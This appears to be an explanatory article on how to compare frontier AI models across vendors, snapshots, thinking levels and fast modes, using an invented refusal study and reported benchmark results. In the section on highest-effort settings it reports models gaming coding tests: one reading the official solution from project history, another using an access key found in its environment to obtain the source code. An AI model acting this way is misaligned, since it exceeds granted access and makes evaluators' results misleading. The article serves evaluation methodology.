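# Comparing frontier AI models across vendors and thinking modes with small samples

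## What is compared when two AI models are compared

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. The most capable are called frontier models. Researchers, businesses and governments compare them to choose one for a job such as writing software, and for safety reasons, such as finding out whether one model refuses harmless requests, gives harsher verdicts or cheats on its tasks more often than another. The basic method is to send each model the same requests and tally the responses. This is complicated by the fact that each vendor sells several models, most of which have several settings, and any of them may answer the same request differently the second time.

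An invented study shows where this leads. Its authors pick one well-known model from each of three vendors, A, B and C, and use it in three settings: standard, extended thinking and fast. In each setting they open three new conversations and ask one question: which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed? People ask this to stay safe, and a few might ask it to do harm, so some replies are lists with warnings and others are refusals. The 27 replies come out like this:

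| Refusals | Standard | Extended thinking | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Vendor B | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Vendor C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The conclusion that "thinking models refuse more often" is true of the 27 conversations it is based on. It is much harder to say whether it is true of thinking models in general, first because it is unclear what "model" refers to.

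### From a brand name to a single run

A brand name such as Claude covers a family of models. Claude currently includes Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends for different kinds of work. Within a family, a *snapshot* is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A snapshot usually has a dated identifier. For example, OpenAI lists `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` beside the plain name `gpt-4o`.

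An undated model name may be a fixed snapshot or an alias that points to one, and the spelling doesn't show which. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Google changes the model behind a "latest" alias such as `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release of that type. Four entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* between 5 May and 6 August 2026 record a new or updated snapshot behind `chat-latest`. Researchers who used such an alias in May and again in July could have tested two different models and reported them as one.

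Identifying what someone tested requires knowing the whole *configuration*, which consists of the snapshot, its thinking setting, its sampling settings (explained below), its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), any tools such as web search, and the host (the company whose computers run the model). The invented study has nine configurations.

The host matters a good deal for refusals because some of them come from outside the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers that it may block a prompt to Claude Fable 5 before the model generates anything. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5, also made by Anthropic, as having the same capabilities as Fable 5 but without the safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Refusal counts for the two models could differ considerably, and the classifiers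 might account for all of the difference. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model identifier fixed, but cautions that updates to the surrounding systems, including the classifiers, occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

A *run* is one fresh conversation, or one attempt at a task, with one configuration. The conversation has to be fresh because, if the researchers asked their question three times in a single conversation, the model would produce its later replies with the earlier ones in its context. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", as does *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some studies say "instance", which causes confusion because the word can also mean a version of a model. The invented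 study has 27 runs and three model versions, so a reader who takes "27 instances" to mean versions will think it covers far more models than it does.

When a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to finish a task, a *harness* also carries out its actions and returns the results to it. The harness consists of the prompts, tools and code through which researchers test the model. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together.

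### Why one question can bring different answers

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The model uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token it could write next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new set of probabilities. This drawing, called *sampling*, repeats until it produces a marker for the end of the answer.

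Suppose that, after the question about cleaning products, one configuration gives a 70% probability to "Never" as the first word (as in "Never mix bleach with ammonia") and 30% to "I" (as in "I can't help with that"). Three runs could produce three answers, three refusals or a mixture, even though the model hasn't changed. The first word also affects the rest of the response, because the probabilities for each later word depend on the text already written.

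*Temperature* is a number that adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1, the software uses them unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely token. At 0.5, for example, the 70% and 30% in the example above become roughly 84% and 16%. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so this configuration should open with "Never" every time.

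Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully solve the problem. Outputs still vary, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, because of provider-side effects such as how requests are batched. A temperature of zero can also hide the behavior researchers want to measure. Here they would probably record no refusals from a configuration that refuses close to a third of requests at temperature 1.

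Specialists already know this, but practice lags behind. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistics of model testing, criticizes evaluators for often treating language models as deterministic, as though each request had only one possible answer.

### Standard, thinking and fast

The columns of the invented table need the same care as its rows. In a standard setting, as most people understand it, the model starts answering at once. In a *thinking mode*, the model first writes out reasoning and then an answer that depends on it. The reasoning is sampled token by token, just as the answer is, so two runs can reason differently about the same question and reach different verdicts. Many vendors also provide an *effort setting*, which controls how much the model reasons.

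Not every model fits this scheme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, thinking is always on in that model, so a study that included it would have no "standard" result if "standard" means "without reasoning". Google lists its voice models Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking under separate identifiers, so comparing thinking with no thinking there is nominally a comparison of two models.

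"Fast" is an even looser term. It can mean the same weights on a quicker service. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed at a higher price, and Anthropic says capability does not change. OpenAI's *Fast mode* is likewise an option that customers select per request for a given model. "Fast" can also mean a smaller model built for speed, such as GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, which OpenAI describes as distilled, meaning trained partly on a larger model's outputs. Or it can mean the same model doing less reasoning. If vendor A's fast option is of the first kind and vendor C's is of the second, the table's "fast" column groups options that have little in common besides speed.

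### Counting a behaviour

A model can give different replies to the same question, so a description of its behaviour has to include how often that behaviour occurs. A *behavioural rate* is the share of runs in which a defined behaviour occurs. Vendor A's thinking configuration refused in all three runs, an observed rate of 100%.

The refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Careful graders with different rules could disagree about a reply that names the poisonous gases but does not say which products make them, or about a question that a filter blocks before the model sees it. A comparison between vendors is therefore meaningful only if graders apply the same rule to all of them. The 100% also applies only to one configuration, one question and perhaps one afternoon. It is an estimate of the rate over very many runs, which could be well below 100%.

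There is less official guidance on testing models' behaviour than on testing their abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tests of how likely a model is to act in a certain way "propensity evaluations", but leaves them out of its guide, which deals mostly with tests of what models can do. Even for ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the US standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

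### Three questions inside one finding

"Thinking models refuse more often" packs together three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

To check whether the result recurs with the same configuration, the researchers would put the same question to the same nine configurations in new runs. If vendor A's thinking configuration now refused in one of three runs, its earlier consistency would look partly like luck. This check takes the least work, and the other two make little sense without it.

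**Does the result hold for new prompts and settings?** The invented study asked only about cleaning products. A model might refuse questions about poisons but answer questions about picking locks, or it might stop refusing when a system prompt says it is assisting a pharmacist. Ten thousand more runs of the same question would give a very precise refusal rate for that question, but would not show how the model responds to other questions or under other system prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the equivalent distinction for ability. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions, and shows that the two require different calculations of uncertainty.

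A difference found in one snapshot may not hold for the vendor's other snapshots or for thinking models in general. In the table, extended thinking produced four more refusals than the standard setting. Three of those four came from vendor A, and vendor B showed no difference. Thinking may make models in general more cautious, or something in the training of one snapshot may make it refuse after reasoning. More runs and more prompts with the same three snapshots cannot distinguish these explanations. A claim about thinking models requires testing a fair number of them, and a claim about vendor A requires testing several of its snapshots.

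A behavioural difference is a *robust pattern* if it persists across new runs, prompts, dates and reasonable settings, within a stated scope. The scope can be narrow. Researchers would need far less data to defend the claim "In this snapshot, thinking raises refusals on household chemistry" than to defend a claim about a vendor or about thinking in general.

### Why samples are often so small

Cost is one reason studies so often use only a handful of runs, prompts and models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. If an agent task used 200,000 of them, each run would cost $10 before any charge for input. For that single task, 27 runs would cost $270, and 100 runs of each of nine configurations would cost $9,000. When the research group Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open models, it averaged over 4 runs of a benchmark instead of the usual 8 to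 32, and gave cost as the reason.

Agent tasks are also slow, because the model takes many steps in sequence and waits for its tools. Grading can be slower than the runs. Software can check whether a program passes its tests, but a person may have to judge whether a reply counts as a refusal or a shortcut counts as cheating. Anthropic calls human graders the gold standard for quality, but says they are expensive and slow. At ten minutes per transcript, 900 runs would take one grader 150 hours.

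Small samples are sometimes reasonable. Anthropic recommends that teams in the early stages of building an agent start with 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes to the system tend to have large, obvious effects. Differences between two finished frontier models may be much subtler.

Finally, vendors replace and withdraw the models themselves. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` to developers on 3 March 2026 and pointed the name at a newer model on 16 March, so anyone who tested it in the first days of March had less than two weeks to repeat the test. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company gave notice of its withdrawal on 8 May, with a shutdown date of 10 August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and promises to keep it for at least a year. Google gives as little as two weeks' notice before it starts to withdraw a preview model, and requests to a retired model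 typically return an error. A researcher who then doubts the results of the original nine conversations can't run more with the same model.

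## What thinking and fast settings change in a model's answer

Suppose the researchers in the invented study send their question about cleaning products to Claude Opus 5.5. Their request specifies the model, the question and a maximum number of output tokens. It can also specify an effort level. If it doesn't, the model uses its default, which is medium according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

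Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the company's servers write the effort level into the prompt, so the model reads it along with the question. The model generates its reasoning, if any, followed by its answer. The servers separate the two and return the answer with a token count and the reason the model stopped. The researchers pay for the reasoning tokens whether or not they can read them.

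### How a model learns effort levels

A word like "medium" affects how much a model reasons only because the developer trained the model to respond to it. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes the usual methods. Training starts with math and coding problems, where software can check the final answer. The model gets a reward for correct answers, and training makes the kind of output that led to them more likely. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, the reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The model still learned to work in steps and correct its own mistakes, because doing so led to more correct answers.

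To get several effort levels from one set of weights, developers can add a label such as "Reasoning effort: low" to the prompt during this training, and subtract something from the reward for every token. In simplified form:

reward = C − λ(e) × T

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens, and λ(e) is the penalty per token at effort level e. If 5,000 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 90%, they add 0.2 to the average reward before the penalty. With a low-effort penalty of 0.0001 per token, the reasoning subtracts 0.5, so the model learns to skip it, but it learns to do the reasoning at high effort if the penalty there is 0.00001 per token, which subtracts only 0.05.

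Developers can also train the model on examples that pair each label with the desired amount of reasoning. For V4, DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of three reasoning modes, then trained a single model to imitate all three. Alibaba's Qwen3 lets users turn reasoning off, which inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply. The model was trained on such examples, so it goes straight to the answer. OpenAI hasn't published its method, but Raschka suspects that GPT-5.6 works much like the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, which take their effort level from the system prompt.

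The reward above depends on correctness and length, not on refusals. Unless a developer trains for it separately, any difference in how often a model refuses at low and high effort is a by-product. One model could easily refuse more often at high effort and another at low effort.

### Levels, budgets and limits

An effort level is guidance that the model has learned to follow, while software enforces a token limit. A limit on output covers the reasoning and the answer together, and a model that reaches it stops, possibly before answering. A thinking budget applies only to the reasoning, so a model that runs out of budget answers from unfinished reasoning. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, the software instructs the model to finish reasoning near the chosen budget. If the model carries on, the software closes the reasoning section and has it write the answer. Anthropic's *Extended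 thinking* describes a similar budget for older Claude models, but Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject requests that set one.

In Claude, the effort setting influences how much work goes into the whole response, not just the reasoning. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 on coding tasks at the higher effort levels, the model sometimes started subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) to review its own work. Fable 5.1 didn't do this on the same tasks. If a study found less cheating at maximum effort, the reason might be that the subagents caught it, rather than that the model thought for longer.

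At a given effort level, current models also adjust how much they reason to suit the request, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. Anthropic says Claude may skip thinking on simple queries at medium effort, almost always thinks at high, and always thinks at the two levels above that. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level.

With "extended thinking" turned on, a model may still not reason in every run. At its default effort, Opus 5.5 might reason about a question on household chemicals in one run and respond without reasoning in the next. If it refused 60% of the time after reasoning and 20% of the time without it, and reasoned in half of its runs, the overall refusal rate would be 40%. Researchers can tell the runs apart because a response without thinking has no thinking block. However, a difference in refusal rates between prompts that made the model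 reason and prompts that didn't can't be credited to reasoning, because the model tends to reason about harder prompts, which it might refuse more often anyway.

Prompt wording also affects whether Claude thinks. Adding "Please think hard before responding" encourages it, and "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 usually follows instructions like the second, but Fable 5.2 keeps thinking at medium effort and above. A study prompt that asks for an immediate verdict might therefore turn off reasoning in the older model but not in the newer one, at the same effort level.

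### What users can set

The information in the table comes from the migration guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Top-p and top-k are settings that limit sampling to the more likely tokens.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the setting | `effort`, beside a separate `thinking` setting | `reasoning.effort`, beside a separate `reasoning.mode` |
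| Levels | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max (each model accepts only some) |
| Default | high on Fable 5.2, medium on Opus 5.5 | medium on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Can users switch reasoning off? | Not on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. On Haiku 5.5, yes, at high effort or below | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. On GPT-6.1 Terra, yes |
| Sampling settings | On Fable 5.2, omit temperature, top-p and top-k | On GPT-6 models, omit temperature and top-p unless effort is none |

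OpenAI's `reasoning.mode` can be set to standard or pro, and pro makes the model do more work on each answer at any effort level. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 models took a thinking budget in tokens, which Gemini 3 replaced with named levels.

Default thinking settings differ between models, even those from the same vendor. Claude Opus 4.8 thinks only if the request turns thinking on, while Opus 5 thinks by default, so a researcher who switches between them by changing only the model name also changes the thinking mode. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists no reasoning as the default for GPT-5.1 and medium effort for the models before it. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium again.

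The thinking level in a study's configuration file may also differ from the one the model received. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* describes docker-agent, a harness with one thinking setting for several vendors. If a model doesn't support the chosen value, requests to OpenAI fail, but for some other vendors the harness substitutes another value or ignores the setting.

In agent studies, the thinking setting on record can also differ from the one the model used. OpenAI lets users change the effort level partway through a conversation, but its responses still show the original level. If a harness turns Claude's thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic disables thinking for that request without returning an error.

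### Three kinds of fast

Vendors and researchers use "fast" for three things, two of which can change a model's behaviour considerably. The third, serving the same model more quickly, should change it very little. In May 2026 Anthropic promised "Same model weights and behavior" in its fast mode for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. By November this line was gone from the documentation. Anthropic still promised the same model with unchanged capabilities, but no longer mentioned behaviour. This may only have been an edit for length.

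OpenAI makes no promise about weights in its guide to Fast mode. It also sells a quicker service, Ultrafast, which OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes as GPT-5.6 Sol running up to 14 times faster than standard, using technology from the chip company Cerebras. The shared model name implies the same weights, but OpenAI doesn't say so outright. If the weights are the same, refusal rates should differ only slightly, because of small numerical differences between machines. Anyone whose conclusion depends on this should run both services and compare.

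A smaller model can differ from a larger one in the same family in any respect, including what it refuses. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Luna as the fastest of the GPT-6 models, but Luna, Terra and Sol are different models, and Raschka points out that OpenAI trained the three separately in the GPT-5.6 generation. If Luna refuses less often than Sol, speed alone doesn't explain the difference. The cause could be Luna's size, training data or safety training.

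The last possibility is that the same model, with the same weights, runs at a lower effort level and reasons less. This may matter a good deal for a verdict that requires weighing evidence, but not for a question about bleach. Users can combine lower effort with quicker service, so the label "fast" isn't enough to tell how much a model reasoned.

Sometimes a fast setting changes the model or has no effect. According to Anthropic, turning on fast mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, switches the user to Opus if the current model doesn't support fast mode, and turning it off doesn't switch back. A before-and-after comparison would then involve two models. OpenAI may process Fast requests at standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Both vendors report the speed used, in a field called `service_tier` at OpenAI and `usage.speed` at Anthropic, so researchers should save this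 field with every run.

### Temperature and hidden reasoning

On GPT-6.1 Terra, a researcher can set the temperature to zero only at effort "none". Older Claude models have a similar restriction. According to Docker, Anthropic requires a temperature of 1 for extended thinking, and docker-agent silently ignores any other value while thinking is on.

If the harness discards the temperature setting only in the thinking condition, a comparison could show an effect of thinking that doesn't exist. Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 30% of runs at temperature 1, with or without reasoning, and the researchers request temperature 0 throughout. The standard condition runs at temperature 0, and the model never refuses. The thinking condition runs at temperature 1, and the model refuses in 30% of runs. Thinking would appear to raise refusals from 0% to 30%, when temperature causes the whole difference.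 Running the standard condition at temperature 1 as well would remove the problem.

Researchers often read a model's reasoning to learn why it refused or cheated, but how much they can see depends on the model. They can read all of it when they run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI hides the reasoning and provides a summary on request. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on its recent models, an empty block. A summary might omit a plan to cheat that appears in the full reasoning, so counting such plans across both kinds of text would tend to make open-weight models look worse.

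Asking the model to explain its reasoning in the answer is a risky way around this, because on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other Claude models, the request may itself cause a refusal, categorized as "reasoning_extraction". In a study of refusals, this instruction could cause some of the refusals being counted.

### When the answer never arrives

Reasoning tokens count towards the output limit, so a model can reach the limit before it starts its answer. OpenAI says its models may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. If an OpenAI model reaches the limit, the response has the status "incomplete" and may contain no visible text. A Claude response that reaches the limit has the stop reason "max_tokens". If either model is cut off before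 it starts its answer, a harness that saves only the text records a blank.

Researchers who want a one-word label or verdict have an obvious reason to set a low limit. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) compared small models with frontier ones at relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a text are related, such as a person and a place of birth. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations that the model finds. On general texts, a half-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task averaged 0.83. GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, both without task-specific training or worked examples.

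The study capped replies at 64 tokens, which is enough to name a relation but leaves almost no room for reasoning. The frontier models' scores are too high for most of their replies to have been blank, so they must usually have answered directly. Sonnet 4.6 answers directly by default unless a request turns thinking on.

Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the small models' better results to training on the task, and don't claim that small models are inherently better. An older type of model that they trained for the task also beat both frontier systems. Their explanation is convincing, but the size of the gap applies only to frontier models that don't reason. Reasoning might have narrowed the gap, or helped very little if the errors came from labelling conventions that a model can learn only from examples.

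Blank replies cause a different problem for behavioural rates, because researchers have to decide what to do with them. Suppose that one thinking configuration would refuse the cleaning question in 40 of 100 runs if it had unlimited tokens. It reasons briefly before most refusals and at length before many of its answers, and the researchers have set a low limit:

| | With no limit | Finished within the limit | Cut off |
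| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Answers | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| All runs | 100 | 66 | 34 |

If the researchers drop the 34 blanks as failed runs, they find 36 refusals in 66 runs, or 55%. A standard configuration with the same true refusal rate of 40%, but which never hits the limit, would then appear to refuse much less often. If refusals needed longer reasoning than answers, dropping the blanks would make the refusal rate look too low instead. Collecting more runs under the same limit would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

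Repeating each failed run until it returns a visible response still gives a tally that approaches 55% refusals, because every attempt has a 36% chance of ending in a visible refusal and a 30% chance of ending in a visible answer. It is better to raise the limit and repeat all 100 runs, including those that finished. If the researchers can't do that, they can report the 34 blanks and the range of possible refusal rates, from 36% if none of the blanks would have been refusals to 70% if all of them would have been.

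## Why the same thinking label does not match across vendors

No standard fixes how much reasoning a thinking level should produce, so the three models that the invented study listed under "extended thinking" did not necessarily receive the same treatment. When *TaxoBench* (2026) had models organize research papers by topic, the "high" setting produced an average of 924 reasoning tokens from xAI's Grok-4 and 12,797 from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that the amount of reasoning varied about 80-fold across five vendors' models, even at each vendor's lightest thinking setting.

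Claude models can skip reasoning on simple requests in most runs, even at a high setting. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), a study of forced choices, Claude Opus 5 reasoned before 24 of 720 answers at high effort and before about a fifth at maximum effort. In another batch of 720 answers from the same study, it reasoned before 68%.

### Twenty tickets at two effort levels

A test of coding agents shows how this affects a ranking. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, September 2026) tested models on 20 feature tickets, which are written requests to add something to an application, in this case one built with the web framework Ruby on Rails. Each model tried each ticket three times at its vendor's default effort and three times at the highest, so each figure below comes from 60 runs.

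| Model | Effort | Runs solved | Cost of 60 runs | Minutes per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium (default) | 21 (35%) | $150 | 9 |
| | max | 32 (53%) | $398 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high (default) | 19 (32%) | $548 | 23 |
| | max | 19 (32%) | $1,146 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high (default) | 15 (25%) | $591 | 24 |
| | max | 19 (32%) | $902 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium (default) | 17 (28%) | $175 | 27 |
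| | high (its highest) | 14 (23%) | $191 | 25 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by two runs at default effort but lost to it by five at the highest settings, so the ranking of these two models depends on which settings are compared.

Both rankings are based on so little data that a single ticket, with its three runs, accounts for 5 percentage points. Gemini's three lost runs were on tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at medium effort, and on 16 of the 20 tickets it kept failing at the same points as before. In *Agents on Rails*, which covers an earlier round of 21 smaller tasks, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) advised readers to treat the scores as 21 observations with about 5 points of noise either way, not as 63 independent trials. By that standard, Gemini's 3-point lead at default effort is almost no evidence of a real difference, and Opus's 8-point lead at the highest settings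 is weak evidence.

Some of the other changes are too large to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, solved none of its 60 runs at medium effort but solved 16 at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it also took 90 steps per run instead of 19 and ran the application's tests five times as often.

However, the highest setting did not increase reasoning equally across models. It multiplied reasoning tokens per step by roughly 3 to 8 for OpenAI's models, but raised them by about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. Because Gemini hardly did any more thinking, its lower score is very weak evidence of how more thinking affects it.

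### Five ways to match configurations

Researchers who compare models have to decide what to hold equal. There are five common candidates:

| Hold equal | Question it answers | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor default | What does a customer get without changing anything? | One vendor's default may be another's maximum |
| Highest setting | What can each model do at its limit? | Limits differ, and extreme settings can cause failures or cheating |
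| Reasoning tokens | Which model does more with the same amount of reasoning? | Tokens differ between vendors, and users can rarely set an exact number |
| Cost | Which model is best for a given budget? | Prices and harnesses affect the result |
| Time | Which model is best by a given deadline? | Server speed and waiting for tools affect the result |

In the Rails test, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 ran at maximum effort by default, while Astra ran at medium. Comparing defaults therefore means comparing Kimi at its maximum effort with Astra well below its maximum. It would also persuade most readers that Luna can't handle feature tickets, even though a customer could get 16 solved runs from it for $29 by changing one setting.

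**Highest setting.** *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tested models on a guessing game, defends running each model at its vendor's highest setting. It argues that matching token counts would put models at settings that aren't native to them. The researchers made an exception for Gemini 3.8 Flash and ran it at medium, because at high effort it used 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens on a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit before completing its answer.

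The number of levels below the limit also differs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have an extra-high level, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stops at high. This difference doesn't always change how the models rank. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tested whether models pick the right meaning of a word, compared all three at high effort and at their best levels, and found the same order both times. However, only one point separated first from third at high effort.

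In a study of cheating, the highest setting can change how often a model cheats. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol programming tasks in which the project's history could reveal the official solution. The model read that solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high. In the Rails test, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash solved 37% of its 60 runs at maximum effort. In 22 of the 60, it used an access key it found in its environment to have another model search the web for the application's source code. When it could no longer access the key, it solved 17%.

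**Reasoning tokens.** This is the hardest kind of matching to achieve, though it sounds the fairest. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out that providers split text into tokens differently and report them differently, so the counts are not directly comparable. Most settings also offer only a few levels, which may not line up across vendors. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so keeping only the runs that used about 3,000 tokens would leave mostly hard questions for a model that usually reasons briefly and mostly easy ones for a model that usually reasons at length.

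Agents can also use similar numbers of tokens per task but work very differently. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied the speed of agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. It tested 56 configurations on 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and 21 on 52 longer tasks from its successor, OSWorld2. On OSWorld at low effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 1,564 tokens per task, including visible output, and scored 91.6%. The older Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated 1,598 and scored 33.6%. The older model spread its tokens over 56 responses per task and the newer one over 19, so the older model wrote about a third as much per response.

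In the Rails test, Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort and Astra at maximum effort cost almost the same, $395 and $398. Astra solved 53% and Grok 17%, a useful comparison for someone with a budget of about $400. Opus and Gemini are harder to match on cost because Opus at its cheaper setting cost three times as much as Gemini at its more expensive one. It might be fair to compare one attempt by Opus with three by Gemini, but the extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked.

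Turning effort down doesn't reliably save money either. On OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost $1.40 per task at low effort and $0.59 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that had failed. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it made about four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

**Time.** Four of the Rails configurations take 23 to 25 minutes per run: Astra at maximum effort (53%), Fable at high (32%), Opus at high (25%) and Gemini at high (23%). If we match models by time, Opus leads Gemini by one run. But time depends on how quickly a vendor's servers respond, so a vendor could change this ranking by adding computers, without changing the model. Aggarwal and colleagues caution that their measurements reflect conditions when they ran the tests.

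### Why there is no single thinking effect

Even if researchers could give every model the same extra reasoning, the effect might differ between models. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one factor (the thinking setting) depends on another (the model).

*CaveBench* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Models answered 200 questions on physical reasoning, and got credit for an answer only if a whole sequence of six events was right. Moving from medium to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's first-answer score from 67% to 73%, but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 20.5% to 6%. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects:

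(73 − 67) − (6 − 20.5) = 6 + 14.5 = 20.5 points

The average effect is a loss of about 4 points, which describes neither model. Adding a third model would change that average, so "the effect of thinking" here depends mostly on which models the researchers picked. Both models reasoned more at high effort, but Gemini reasoned only 9% more, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in its score. Perhaps some runs hit an output limit, as in the guessing game.

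Models from a single vendor can differ just as much. In *Humanity's First Exam*, moving from low to high effort raised a reliability score by 19.9 points for Gemini 4 Argon but lowered it by 2.5 points for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would therefore be no safer to claim that thinking helps Google's models than to claim that it helps models in general.

The effect of raising the effort level also depends on the task. Going from low to medium effort left Gemini 3.8 Flash's OSWorld score at 91.6%, where it had little room to improve, but raised its score on the longer OSWorld2 tasks from 35.3% to 59.9%. Going from medium to high then added only 0.2 points on OSWorld2 and lowered the OSWorld score by 4 points. Together with the losses in the Rails test and *CaveBench*, these results suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash gains little from its high setting, a claim that has better support than any general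 claim about thinking.

Many reported effects are too small to show even their direction. In FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, a company that sells AI research tools tested four models on more than 150 web research tasks, such as checking facts and finding datasets:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Cost per task, low to high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | – | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 |
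| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | – | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | – | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |

FutureSearch concludes that more effort gave equal or worse results in three of the four models, and calls GPT-5's loss a "3-point accuracy penalty". The loss is 1.5 points, or about 3% of the score. On 150 tasks, 2 points is three tasks, and FutureSearch reports no confidence intervals. It treats the 1.9-point gain for Opus 4.6 as meaningful, but that gain is no larger than Gemini's loss, and either could be noise. Its explanation, that models second-guess good findings and chase marginal sources, is plausible, but it provides no counts or transcripts. The evidence is stronger that high effort cost about one and a half to three times as much and made little visible difference to the score.

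ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, avoided the problem of comparing vendors' labels by running one base model, GPT-5, at three effort levels. The model answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated how confident it was in each answer. The researchers repeated the whole test three times and calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better.

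| GPT-5 effort | Brier score | Standard deviation over three runs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.141 | 0.016 | 74.9% |
| Standard | 0.117 | 0.006 | 76.6% |
| High | 0.121 | 0.010 | 75.8% |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues say that effort "broadly tracks" calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The step from low to standard supports this, since the improvement of 0.024 is larger than the run-to-run variation. High effort scored slightly worse than standard, but by only 0.004, which is well within that variation. Replies without a usable answer, many of them refusals to quote copyrighted books, didn't rise steadily with effort either. There were 19 at low, 23 at standard and 13 at high, out of 600 each.

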